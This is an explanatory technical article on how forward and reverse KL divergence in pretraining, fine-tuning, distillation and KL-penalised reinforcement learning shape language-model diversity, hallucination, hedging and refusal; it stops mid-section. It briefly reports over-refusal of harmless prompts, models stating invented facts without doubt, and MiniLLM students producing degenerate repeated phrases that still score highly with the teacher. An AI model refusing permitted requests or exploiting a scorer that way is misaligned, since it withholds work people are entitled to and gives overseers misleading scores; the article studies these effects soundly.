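# How the choice of divergence shapes diversity, hallucination, hedging and refusal in models trained by imitation

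## Imitation as matching one distribution to another

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. Roboticists have long used it to teach machines from recordings of people driving or moving an arm, and large language models first learn to write this way. A language model's demonstrator can be the people who wrote its training text or another model whose answers it learns to imitate. Training requires a measure of how far the model is from the demonstrator and an algorithm that adjusts the model to reduce that measure.

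Statisticians call such a number a divergence, and there are many. The usual ones define a perfect copy the same way but rank imperfect copies differently. Language models are imperfect copies in practice, so the choice of divergence may affect how varied a model's answers are, how often it invents facts, how it expresses doubt and which requests it refuses.

### Three forms of imitation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix (the prompt plus any of the answer generated so far), it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model also defines a distribution over complete texts. We write q for that distribution and p for the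 demonstrator's. Human writers also have a p, at least in the abstract, since some share of them would answer a given question one way and some share another. Nobody can write this p down, but every human-written document is a sample from it.

In pretraining, developers adjust a model so that it assigns high probability to each next token in a large body of human text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe this as fitting a probability model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of prompts, each paired with an answer that someone wrote to show how to respond.

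In distillation, the demonstrator is a model. A student model learns to copy a teacher model, usually because the teacher is too large or too expensive to run everywhere. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes classical distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's whole distribution at each position, from sequence-level distillation, in which it trains on text that the teacher wrote. Classical distillation gives the student more information at each position. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a written text supplies one token, "Canberra", while the teacher's distribution might assign a probability of 0.93 to "Canberra", 0.05 to "Sydney" and tiny amounts to thousands of other tokens. Sequence-level distillation discards these probabilities, so it is supervised fine-tuning on text written by the teacher.

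All of this fits one description if we treat human text as samples from an implicit teacher whose probabilities we can't read. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) take this view in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, which allows results about distillation to apply to pretraining.

### Cross-entropy and the two KL divergences

The loss that developers minimise in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y) over the demonstrator's outputs y. It is small when the model gives high probability to what the demonstrator actually writes. Subtracting and adding log p(y) inside the average splits it in two:

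−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the demonstrator's entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero for a demonstrator who always gives the same output and highest for one who gives every possible output equally often. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in the direction known as forward KL. Since q does not appear in H(p), no change to the model can alter that term, and whatever lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by exactly the same amount. Maximum-likelihood training is forward-KL minimisation, whether or not the developers had a divergence in mind. (The demonstrator has to stay fixed, as Song and Zheng note. Some newer methods use a copy of the student as its own teacher and update that copy along the way.)

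The loss also cannot fall below the entropy term. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this minimum with the loss of the best possible predictor, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses that it is a property of the data, not the model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already split the loss this way. It tracked how loss falls as computing power grows, then treated a fitted constant as an estimate of the data's entropy and the rest of the loss as an approximate forward KL. Nobody can measure the entropy of human text directly, so the estimate depends on assumptions about infinite data and compute. A loss figure alone does not show how closely a model matches its demonstrator, because the same figure could come from a near-perfect fit to varied text or a poor fit to predictable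 text.

Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

Forward KL averages over what the demonstrator does, reverse KL over what the model does. A small example is enough to show that they differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The demonstrator gives A nine times in ten, so p = (0.9, 0.1), while the model splits evenly, so q = (0.5, 0.5). With natural logarithms,

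KL(p‖q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

KL(q‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The demonstrator's entropy is 0.325 and the cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.693, which is 0.325 + 0.368 as the identity requires. Other models measured against the same demonstrator give these values:

| Model's distribution q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
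| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.89, 0.11) | 0.00052 | 0.00054 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| (1, 0) | infinite | 0.105 |

Either direction can be the larger. Here reverse KL is larger for the models that give B too often, and forward KL is larger for those that give it too rarely. The model in the last row never answers B, so it leaves out part of the demonstrator's support, the set of outputs to which the demonstrator gives positive probability. Its forward KL is therefore infinite, however rarely the demonstrator answers B, while its reverse KL is only 0.105. Real language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs an exact zero, so in practice the forward KL becomes very large instead of infinite.

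### What a developer can compute

Suppose a developer has a thousand of the demonstrator's answers and no other access to the demonstrator. Averaging −log q over those answers estimates the cross-entropy, and every number in the average comes from the developer's own model. Forward KL differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so the samples are enough to minimise it. Reverse KL is harder to minimise because it contains log p(y) for answers that the model produced. If there were only two possible answers, the developer could estimate p by counting how often the demonstrator gives each, but counting fails for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and one that is missing from the sample may be ordinary or may be something the demonstrator would never write.

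Pretraining on human text therefore leaves the developer no direct way to minimise reverse KL, as Zucchet and Linderman point out. The same limit applies to many teacher models. *SODA* (2026) gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples of proprietary models that return text without probabilities, and describes fine-tuning on their answers as the standard baseline. If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, reverse KL can be minimised directly, because the student writes an answer, the teacher scores it, and both p and q are known at every token. A clean comparison of divergences needs a teacher of this kind, since a model pretrained on web text and one distilled with reverse KL would differ in demonstrator and training text as well as in divergence.

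When the expert's probabilities are unknown, as they normally are in robotics, a classifier can estimate their ratio to the learner's. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the expert's samples from the learner's. If the discriminator were perfect and trained on equal numbers of each, its odds that y came from the expert would be exactly p(y)/q(y). Both KLs use this ratio, as do other f-divergences such as Jensen–Shannon and total variation. An imperfect discriminator gives only a lower bound on the divergence. Ke and colleagues warn that for reverse KL, the discriminator may have to learn a complicated function and training may be slow.

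*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator to train one language model to imitate another. The student writes answers, the discriminator scores how closely each one resembles the teacher's, and reinforcement learning trains the student to raise its scores. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and GPT-4o as grader, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 52.1, compared with 51.7 for the teacher and 50.6 for a student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. Evidently, a student can learn more from a closed teacher's text than it does through fine-tuning. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the divergence, though, because the student also trains on its own text instead of the teacher's, and the discriminator's loss is not an estimate of reverse KL.

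### When the choice matters

Both KL divergences, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are non-negative and equal zero only when q = p. A model that can match p exactly, and trains until it does, therefore learns the same distribution under all of them.

The forward and reverse KL also have similar values when the model is close to p. In the table, they are nearly equal for the model at (0.89, 0.11). Zucchet and Linderman prove more generally that, close to p, the two produce the same training updates to a first approximation, provided the source of the prefixes stays the same. They also built a toy language model, a single layer that maps each context to a next-token distribution. When there were few enough contexts for the layer to fit the teacher, the student's entropy was almost the same whichever divergence they used, but the results differed between divergences when there were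 more contexts than the layer could fit.

The difference between training with forward and reverse KL depends on training time as well as the student's capacity. *On LLM Knowledge Distillation*, an ICLR Blogposts explainer with small experiments, uses a target curve with two peaks. A student with only one peak settles in different places under the two KLs. A student with two peaks recovers the target under both, but takes about 100 steps with forward KL and about 350 with reverse KL, so stopping at step 150 would leave a difference that further training removes. These step counts come from one toy problem and one set of optimiser settings, but developers often stop training language models before they converge because the computing budget is better used elsewhere.

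Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the demonstrator. Ke and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. Their learner can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it cannot copy both habits. Fitted by forward KL, it centres the curve between them and drives into the obstacle. When a model cannot match the demonstrator exactly, the choice of divergence determines how it fails, whether or not the designer considered this. The same is true in the two-answer example. If the model could only split evenly or always answer A, minimising forward KL would select the even split (0.368 against infinity), while minimising reverse KL would select always answering A (0.105 against 0.511).

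A language model can fail to match p for reasons other than its size. Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors caused by a poor model class from errors caused by finite data. For example, adding parameters will not help a model learn a person's birthday that never appears in the training text. In some forms of distillation, the student has to match a teacher distribution that depends on privileged context, such as a worked solution, that the student will not have when it is used.

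### The behaviours at issue

Output diversity is the variety of answers a model gives to the same prompt. Entropy measures it only roughly, because it counts two wordings of one idea as different outputs. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean producing confident, plausible falsehoods. A model is calibrated when the confidence it assigns or states matches how often it is right. Over-refusal is refusing harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of such prompts, including XSTest and OR-Bench, which *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes.

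Hedging can mean spreading probability over several answers or saying that one is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model spread its probability over several dates but stated each one as fact, so a user who asked once would have seen no sign of doubt.

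Either kind of hedging can occur without the other. A model that always writes "I don't know" has zero entropy over its answers, while one that picks evenly among 365 dates has high entropy but never voices doubt. A divergence treats "I don't know" like any other output, with a probability under p and a probability under q. If the demonstrators know the dates and never write that sentence, minimizing forward KL doesn't train the model to write it either, even when the model lacks their knowledge. Below, a "hedged answer" always means one that states doubt in words.

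The gap between the two senses can be measured. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) sampled 20 more answers to each question, took the share that contradicted the original answer as the model's internal uncertainty, and compared it with how decisively the original was worded. Under an ordinary question prompt, none of the GPT and Gemini models they tested expressed any uncertainty, even where their sampled answers conflicted. Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped only a little, because they often hedged answers that they gave consistently. Those models are now old, but in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) still judge language models poor at expressing their uncertainty. They also propose reserving the word hallucination for errors stated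 without suitable qualification, so a wrong date offered as a guess would not count.

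## Forward KL: why maximum likelihood spreads probability

Each output y contributes p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] to the forward KL. This term grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero if the demonstrator sometimes writes y, but it is zero for any y the demonstrator never writes, however much probability the model gives it. Arjovsky (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, describes the same asymmetry for generative models in general, where the forward KL penalizes a model extremely heavily for failing to cover part of the data and extremely lightly for producing fake-looking samples.

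Forward KL does slightly penalize outputs the demonstrator never writes, because probabilities sum to one and whatever the model gives to these stray outputs it takes away from real ones. Suppose again that the demonstrator answers A nine times in ten and B otherwise. A model that gives A 0.81, B 0.09 and stray outputs the remaining 0.10 has a forward KL of log(1/0.9), or 0.105, whether the stray outputs are harmless misspellings or dangerous falsehoods. A model that produces only A and B but gives B one chance in a million has a forward KL of 1.06, ten times as much. A model that has to err somewhere therefore usually gets a lower loss by being too broad than by being too narrow.

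### What each training step does

Researchers call the scores that enter the softmax function logits. Softmax exponentiates each logit z_j and divides by the total, so q_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k). In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy after one prefix is

−Σ p_j z_j + log Σ exp(z_k)

and its derivative with respect to z_j is q_j − p_j. Training moves each logit against its derivative. Tokens that the model under-rates go up, tokens that it over-rates go down, and the size of the push is the size of the gap. (Real training adjusts weights that all prefixes share, so the logits can't move independently.)

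The loss has no upper limit, but its derivative with respect to each logit always lies between −1 and 1, as Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) point out in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*. The derivative also stays large when q_j is tiny. For the model that gives B one chance in a million, the derivative for B's logit is −0.1, so B's probability starts to rise at once. The reverse-KL derivative has an extra factor of q_j, which makes it about −0.00001 for the same model. Luong and colleagues consider the forward-KL behaviour a drawback for small students, which have to match a long tail of rare tokens across a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000.

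For a token that the demonstrator never uses, the derivative is q_j, so the downward push weakens as the token's probability falls. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) calculate how slowly this probability falls. They take a prefix that k of the d tokens in the vocabulary can follow, all equally often, and train on the exact probabilities. Late in training, after time t, the forward KL is about k(d−k)/(td). Nearly all of that is probability still on the d−k wrong tokens, so halving this probability takes twice as much training. A prefix with ten possible next tokens leaves about ten times as much probability on wrong tokens as a prefix with one, provided the vocabulary is much larger than ten.

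Pretraining is even harder because each position in a document shows only one token, not the probabilities of all the tokens that could have appeared there. The gradients from these single tokens average out to the right direction over many documents, but their randomness adds error. This error is zero when only one token can follow and grows with the number of alternatives.

### Why entropy equals the training loss

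Zucchet and Linderman prove that a model trained by forward KL spreads probability more widely, on average, than its demonstrator, and they show exactly how much more. Their proof requires considering only one kind of change to the model.

Take the output weights, the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prefix into logits, and multiply them by 1 + ε. Every logit grows by the same factor. A positive ε makes the distribution more peaked and a negative one flattens it. The cross-entropy after one prefix becomes

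−(1+ε) Σ p_j z_j + log Σ exp((1+ε) z_j)

and its derivative at ε = 0 is

Σ q_j z_j − Σ p_j z_j

This is the average logit of the tokens the model would write, minus the average logit of the tokens the demonstrator would write.

Now suppose that training has reached a stationary point, where no small change to the weights alters the loss to first order. Rescaling is one such change, so the derivative, averaged over the training prefixes, has to be zero. Writing E for that average,

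E[Σ q_j z_j] = E[Σ p_j z_j]

Softmax also gives log q_j = z_j − log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. After any one prefix, log Z is the same for every token, so subtracting it from both sides preserves the equality:

E[Σ q_j log q_j] = E[Σ p_j log q_j]

With the signs reversed, the left side is the model's entropy and the right side is the cross-entropy, which is the training loss. Splitting the cross-entropy into the demonstrator's entropy and the forward KL gives the result:

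E[H(q)] = training loss = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p‖q)]

Since KL is never negative, the model's average entropy is at least as high as the demonstrator's, and the difference equals the divergence that remains after training.

Suppose a model can't tell two equally common prefixes apart and has to give the same answer distribution after both. The demonstrator answers (0.9, 0.1) after the first and (0.5, 0.5) after the second. The forward-KL optimum is the average, (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.611. The demonstrator's average entropy is 0.509 and the average forward KL is 0.102, which add up to 0.611, as the identity requires. The identity applies to averages over prefixes, so the model can still be less spread out than the demonstrator after a particular prefix. After the second prefix, the model's entropy is 0.611 and the demonstrator's is 0.693. The identity would hold prefix by prefix only if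 the model could rescale its logits separately for each prefix, for example through a learned temperature that depends on the input.

The conditions are otherwise mild. The model needs a softmax output whose weights can grow or shrink freely, and training has to reach a stationary point of the average forward KL. A local optimum is enough, and the model doesn't have to be close to the demonstrator. It doesn't matter who wrote the prefixes, as long as their mix stays fixed and both averages are taken over the same prefixes.

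Because of that last condition, a model can satisfy the identity on human prefixes and still become steadily more erratic as it continues its own text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proved a version of the identity for whole texts. They raise the model's probability for each complete text to a power, renormalise, and choose the power that minimises cross-entropy. The entropy of the adjusted model's own writing then equals its loss on real text. Doing this exactly requires summing over every possible text, so ordinary training doesn't do it. Without the adjustment, they found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss or entropy per word, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between.) Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration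 of Language Models*, found the same rise in entropy in much newer base models, including ones with 70 billion parameters.

### A toy model with shared weights

Textbooks usually illustrate forward KL by fitting one bell curve to a mixture of several. Zucchet and Linderman consider this a poor guide to language models, because the example uses continuous distributions and no neural network. They propose a single-layer toy model instead.

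The toy model has a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each context stands in for a prefix and has a fixed random list of 128 numbers, which one weight matrix turns into 64 logits. Each context also has a randomly drawn teacher distribution with a perplexity between 1 and 16. By default, 2,048 contexts share the matrix. Its 8,192 weights and 64 biases can't reproduce 2,048 distributions with 63 free probabilities each, about 129,000 numbers, so fitting one context better means fitting others worse. The same problem arises in a real language model, where the same weights serve every prefix, but here the experimenter can make the fit easier or harder by changing the number of contexts.

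Zucchet and Linderman varied that number from 192 to 67,584 and, separately, the teacher's perplexity from 1 to 32. Whenever the student couldn't match the teacher, it ended up with more entropy than the teacher under forward KL and usually with less under reverse KL. The toy model treats each context separately, so it has no sequences. They argue that this matters little, because distillation programs normally treat the sampled text as given and don't train through the sampling step.

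The identity gives the amount of extra entropy but not which tokens account for it. A model could spread probability too evenly over tokens the demonstrator uses, or give some to tokens the demonstrator never uses. To find out which, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on text with a known distribution. They counted how often each word follows each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, generated new text from those counts, and trained a 4-million-parameter transformer on 100 million tokens of it. The model systematically gave probability to words that never follow a given pair, and its predictions had more entropy than the true distribution. Among pairs that were equally common in training, the fit was worse for those with more possible next words.

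Training on the full distribution instead of sampled words helped where many words could follow but made almost no difference where only one could. The true distribution of real text is unknown, so the larger OLMo 2 13B stood in for it when OLMo 2 1B was compared on real text. The smaller model again diverged most where the larger one was most uncertain. This supports the account less directly, since the larger model is an imperfect copy of human writing.

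### Checks on OLMo 2 and Pythia

Testing the identity doesn't require knowing the entropy of human text, because the model's probabilities and the text it trained on are enough to compute both its entropy and its loss. The test could easily have failed, since developers usually stop pretraining before the loss has settled.

Zucchet and Linderman compared average entropy with average loss in OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data. The two matched closely at the end of pretraining in the models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They also matched at the end of the first of OLMo 2's two pretraining stages, and in eight Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each average covered about two million tokens. Larger models had lower loss and, as the identity requires, lower entropy.

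A perfect copy of the demonstrator would also pass this test, so passing it shows that the models were close to a stationary point but doesn't show how much of their entropy is excess. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models err by putting probability outside the data's support rather than by being overconfident about likely tokens. The identity implies that the models are too spread out on average, but the claim about where the probability goes rests more on the TinyStories experiment.

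After supervised fine-tuning, entropy matched loss on the fine-tuning data but no longer did so on the pretraining data, as the proof predicts. Fine-tuning moves the model toward a stationary point on the new data alone, so nothing keeps entropy and loss equal on the pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained models' entropy also matched their loss on the fine-tuning data, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

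Cao and colleagues saw a related change when they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' own text and raised their loss on human text, and the largest Qwen2.5 models ended up with entropy below their loss. Developers of instruction-tuned models often add other kinds of training after supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that cross-entropy alone caused the change.

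### Why fine-tuned models are less varied

Fine-tuned models give similar answers even though forward KL should spread probability, and several researchers attribute this to the loss itself. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that cross-entropy reduces diversity because it maximises the likelihood of the observed answers without accounting for other possible ones. *SED-SFT* (2026) makes the same argument and describes a model that converges quickly on the single labelled answer.

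Fine-tuning does narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, and measured how much each model's answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording. On their set of small prompts, overlap rose in all six models. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5. On story continuations, overlap rose in every model except Qwen-3-8B, which had already been through post-training.

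These measurements compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, whereas the identity compares it with the demonstrator. The base model learned from varied web text, while fine-tuning answers tend to share a tone, format and length, so their entropy is low. As the model moves from imitating the web towards imitating these answers, it loses entropy, but it can still end up with more than the answers have. The OLMo 2 results fit this explanation. Entropy fell on both kinds of data during fine-tuning, yet it still equalled the loss on the fine-tuning data. The toy model behaves the same way when the teacher's entropy is far below the student's starting entropy.

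So the low entropy of fine-tuned models doesn't show that forward KL concentrates probability. But cross-entropy can keep less variety than the data allow. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained the same models on the same answers with a different loss. It applies cross-entropy to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, which leaves the original broader, and gives extra weight to many of the tokens to which the model gives too little probability. With this loss, the Mistral model's overlap on small prompts was 21.2, compared with 44.5 under cross-entropy, and its quality score was 4.0, compared with 4.2. They attribute the narrowing under cross-entropy to the forgetting of what the model learned in pretraining and the neglect of rare patterns in a small dataset.

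### When demonstrations are few

Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence between the distribution that the training data represent and the model. If a model trains repeatedly on a few thousand answers, that distribution is the collection of answers itself, which can be much narrower than the range of answers their writers would give.

If the developer collects five answers from the demonstrator who answers B one time in ten, the chance that none of them is B is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A model that fits five As perfectly always answers A. Its training loss and entropy are both zero, so the identity holds, but its forward KL from the real demonstrator is infinite. A softmax model never gives B a probability of exactly zero, but each further pass over the same five answers brings that probability closer to zero. The complaint in *SED-SFT* is right in this situation, because the model does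 converge on the answers it has seen. The training loss doesn't show the problem, and only fresh answers from the same demonstrator would reveal it.

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study this loss of coverage in robotics, where the counterpart of supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, which trains a robot to predict the demonstrator's next action. Their theory covers the simplest case, where the situations and actions are finite and cloning amounts to counting. If the demonstrator took an action in three of ten recorded visits to a situation, that action gets probability 0.3, and an action the demonstrator never took there gets zero. They prove that in some tasks, with too few demonstrations, the cloned robot has at least an even chance of giving zero probability to every way of performing nearly as well as the demonstrator. Reinforcement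 learning from the robot's own attempts can't fix this, because the robot never tries the missing actions.

Adding a little random behaviour everywhere restores coverage but damages performance in situations where the demonstrations were already sufficient. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead start by assuming that every way of behaving is equally likely, then average over all the demonstrators that could have produced the data. In the counting case, this means adding one to each count. Five As and no Bs then give B a probability of 1/7, while 4,500 As and 500 Bs give it almost exactly 0.1. The method therefore spreads probability noticeably only where there are few demonstrations. Mixing a suitable amount of this estimate into the cloned policy keeps its performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and ensures that the robot sometimes tries everything the demonstrator does.

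Robot actions are continuous, so in the experiments the method trains several predictors on resampled demonstrations and adds noise to the training actions where the predictors disagree. On 16 simulated tasks, this made little difference at first, with 23.5% success against 22.2% for ordinary cloning. The robot then chose the best of several sampled actions, using a scoring function trained on 2,000 practice runs. Success rose to 63.4% with the new method and 36.3% with ordinary cloning. Noise of a fixed size reached 47.6%, so part of the gain over ordinary cloning came from adding any variety and part from adding it where the demonstrations were uncertain.

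They didn't test language models. A pretrained language model starts fine-tuning with a broad distribution instead of an empty table of counts, so it may keep giving some probability to answers that the demonstrations omit. How much it keeps depends on how long it trains on the demonstrations and how far its weights move.

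## Reverse KL: why it concentrates, and when it does not

Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs. An output that the model never gives therefore adds nothing to it, even if the demonstrator gives that output often. But reverse KL is infinite if the model ever gives an output that the demonstrator never would. Many researchers conclude that reverse KL makes a model concentrate on part of what its demonstrator does, but they disagree about whether this holds for language models.

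### Two opposing terms

Reverse KL splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = −Σ q(y) log p(y) − H(q)

Reverse KL is the average of −log p over the model's outputs, minus the model's entropy H(q). The first term measures how unlikely those outputs are under the demonstrator, and it is lowest for a model that always gives the demonstrator's most likely output. Subtracting the entropy favors a model that spreads its probability over more outputs. Suppose the demonstrator answers A nine times in ten and B otherwise. A model that always answers A has a first term of 0.105 and no entropy, so its reverse KL is 0.105. A perfect copy has a higher first term, 0.325, but its entropy is also 0.325, so its reverse KL is zero.

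Reverse KL therefore penalizes a model only slightly for leaving outputs out. If a model drops outputs that the demonstrator produces a tenth of the time and copies the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats.

A model trained with reverse KL concentrates when it can't spread probability over more outputs without also producing ones the demonstrator rarely produces. Suppose there are three possible answers, and a limited model can either give A 98% of the time or split evenly among all three.

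| Demonstrator's p(A, B, C) | Model's q(A, B, C) | Surprise | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.630 | 1.593 |
| (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | even split | 2.004 | 1.099 | 0.905 | 0.356 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.814 | 0.112 | 0.702 | 1.593 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | even split | 1.300 | 1.099 | 0.201 | 0.150 |

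When the demonstrator gives C only 1% of the time, minimising reverse KL selects the model that nearly always answers A, because the even split has 0.99 more entropy but 1.26 more surprise. When C's share is 10%, the even split has the lower reverse KL. The selection changes at a share of about 2.3%. Minimising forward KL selects the even split at both 1% and 10%.

### Why rare tokens get little correction

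Raising one logit z_j raises q_j and lowers every other probability in proportion to its size. Applying this to reverse KL, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) does step by step, gives the derivative

q_j [log(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p)]

The KL inside the bracket is the model's average log ratio. Training lowers the logits of tokens whose log ratio is above that average and raises the logits of those below it. The factor q_j scales each token's update by the model's probability for that token.

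*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the derivative vanishes as q_j approaches zero, because q_j shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. In the earlier example, the model gives B one chance in a million and the demonstrator gives it one in ten. If the two logits can move freely and training uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, forward KL takes about 12 steps to make B ten times as likely, while reverse KL takes about 40,000. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales its steps and would narrow the gap. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* presents this as a result about speed. The optimum is the same, and training on other prefixes may still raise the token's probability because all prefixes share the model's weights.

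Some shortcuts weaken the correction further. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) computes reverse KL over only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, so the other tokens get no direct correction. Another shortcut is to train on one sampled token per position. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that rare tokens then produce large updates when the student samples them. However, the student seldom does.

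Updates are also small on tokens the student is nearly certain about, even when the teacher disagrees. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student only on tokens to which it gave more than 90% probability, and the student still improved substantially. So the student can still have something to learn from tokens that get small updates.

### From robots to language models

Ke and colleagues used their example of the racing driver to argue for reverse KL in robotics. Under reverse KL, a learner limited to one bell curve always passes the obstacle on the same side. The side depends on where training starts and how often the driver uses each one. Ke and colleagues consider this a better failure than steering between the two sides, into the obstacle, because one safe habit is enough for many tasks.

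Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to language models in *MiniLLM*. They reasoned that a large teacher has more ways of answering than a small student can represent, so forward KL would push the student to write text the teacher wouldn't. Their method trains the student on sampled answers with reinforcement learning, using log(p/q) at each token as the reward. Small students sometimes produced degenerate answers, such as repeated phrases, that received high scores from the teacher. Gu and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling training text from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. They also had to correct a bias towards short or even empty answers.

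The AI company Thinking Machines helped popularise a simpler version in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). Each token's reward depends only on that token, and the method needs little more than a one-line change to existing reinforcement-learning code. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning, and 70% after about 150 steps of distillation. The order matters because fine-tuning makes new tokens likely enough for reverse KL to work on them.

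Thinking Machines also calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But a teacher can also assign high probability to bad text, such as the repeated phrases in *MiniLLM*, so a low value does not guarantee good output.

### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Reverse KL also appears in reinforcement learning with no teacher. Developers train a model to earn a reward r(y), perhaps for answers that people prefer or that pass a correctness check, and penalise it for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training. The objective to maximise is

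Σ q(y) r(y) − τ KL(q‖p_ref)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is the most common direction for the penalty, which is large when the new model often writes text that the reference finds unlikely.

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference according to reward:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

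Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into the objective makes p_ref cancel, leaving

τ log Z − τ KL(q‖p*)

The first part doesn't depend on q, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to p*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows. The model is therefore imitating an unobserved demonstrator, p*, which is the reference model reweighted towards high reward.

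*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the tendency of reinforcement learning to settle on one kind of solution to reverse KL. But the tilted target may itself be narrow. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by method X 60% of the time and by method Y 30% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. With a reward of 1 for either method, 0 for a wrong answer and τ = 0.1, the target almost eliminates wrong answers but keeps the two methods in their original proportion, with X at two-thirds and Y at one-third. If the reward for Y is 0.9 instead, Y's share falls to 16%. If τ is also cut to 0.01, it falls to about 2 in 100,000. A model that matched this last target perfectly would almost never use Y, whichever divergence it had minimised.

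*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model under the penalty gives positive probability to everything the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak, because a probability of 2 in 100,000 would satisfy it. The penalty does help, though, because it contains the entropy term. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that maximising reward alone would leave a model producing only the best-scoring text. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses planning tasks and finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

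### The dispute over "mode-seeking"

A mode is a peak of a distribution. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the usual reason for calling reverse KL mode-seeking: it penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for dropping modes the teacher covers. The claim about dropped modes is too strong, since a student that drops a tenth of the teacher's outputs but otherwise matches it has a reverse KL of 0.105 nats.

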